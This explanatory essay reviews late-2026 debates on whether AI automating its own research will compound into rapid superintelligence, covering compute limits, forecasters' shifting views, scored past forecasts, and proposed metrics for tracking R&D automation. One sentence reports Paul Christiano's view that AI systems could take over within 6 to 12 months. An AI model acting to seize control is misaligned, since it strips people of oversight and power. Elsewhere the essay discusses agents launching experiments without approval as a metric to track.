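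Ho and Whitfill called their paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and it seems that experiments could narrow the dispute over compute. A company could give similar teams the same agents and different amounts of compute for a few months, then compare how much each team's discoveries improve a large training run. It could also check how often small trials of its past algorithms had predicted the gain at full scale. Past trends cannot separate these effects well, because labour, compute and software all grew at once.

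### Skill at research and skill at everything else

Even if AI research accelerates sharply, the resulting systems may mainly be good at AI research. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) examines when feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without more people or chips. The note, by two of the nine economists who wrote a paper with nearly the same title, lists reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, and capability gains that are specific to research and development. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. In the economists' model, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress.

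Tadepalli's main objection to the November forecasts is that they treat general superintelligence as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect it to take much longer usually think that the later steps need data from outside computing. An agent can test a training method within hours, but AI may need slower feedback from laboratories and markets to become much better than people at biology or at running a company. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings at Anthropic do not bear on this, because they concern only progress towards automating AI research.

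This also limits what forecasters can learn from r. The estimates come from areas such as language modelling, where researchers could measure each gain in efficiency on a fixed test. Nobody has a comparable estimate for skills that take months to test.

### Forecasters and their reasons

Opinions moved quickly in November 2026, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the changes that followed METR's assessment. The researcher Paul Christiano now considers very rapid progress imminent and thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

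A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Mathematics is in one way a good model for AI research, since hard proofs can take people years and AI has now produced some. But a proof-checker can accept or reject a proof immediately. Patel's first date, for AI research, depends on how much of that research can be checked as easily. The 2030 date covers every field, so it requires such checking to be possible much more widely.

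Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The two figures are consistent if Erdil thinks that progress will either compound soon or be slowed for a long time by tasks that are hard to automate. Davidson and Houlden cite an earlier argument by Erdil and Matthew Barnett that a software explosion would probably run out within one tenfold gain in efficiency, but Davidson and Houlden's own model allows for at least six such gains.

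Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their view is compatible with an early date for a superhuman coder, but not with everything else following within months, because each hospital or court that adopts AI has to go through its own long project with slow feedback.

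The accuracy of past forecasts gives some indication of whom to believe. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that professional superforecasters and the public had expected far too little, AI experts had expected somewhat too little, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that models would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

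This record is a good reason to distrust late dates for anything a benchmark can measure. It is weaker evidence about compounding, because almost all the forecasts Todd could score concern benchmarks, revenue and other quantities that are easy to count. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress on the same kinds of quantities than occurred. It is too early to score its boldest claims, which concern what happens after the superhuman coder arrives.

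### Measurements that could tell the views apart

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so they provide little evidence about who chooses the experiments. Several of the metrics would show whether AI is taking over whole research projects or only the short, checkable parts. The table gives one plausible interpretation of five of them.

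| Metric | If agents take over short cycles only | If agents take over long projects |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | less coding, more choosing, reviewing and interpreting | less time on all of these |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as which training run to start | advice at most | AI makes or drafts most decisions |
| Number of human researchers | steady or rising | falling while progress continues |
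| Actions that agents may take without approval | small and easy to reverse | launching large experiments, changing plans |
| Share of AI-written code and analyses that later prove defective | low where tests exist, high elsewhere | low even where no test exists |

None of these signs is reliable alone. A company might keep its researchers for legal or safety reasons after it stops needing them, or let agents launch large experiments because it is in a hurry. Tracking defects would help interpret a rise in unsupervised decisions, since more defects would suggest haste and fewer would suggest skill at long projects.

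Three other metrics bear on r and on the compute dispute: the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of people, and how a company divides its compute between training, experiments and running its own agents. With all three, an outsider could begin to separate the effect of more labour from that of more chips, which isn't possible with the published estimates of r. The case for compounding would be much stronger if efficiency rose quickly while experimental compute stayed on trend. If efficiency rose only when experimental compute did, Tadepalli's explanation would look right.

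Companies already have most of these numbers or could produce them with little work. Tracking researchers' time is harder because it needs special software and raises privacy concerns. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep secret how they divide their compute, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.
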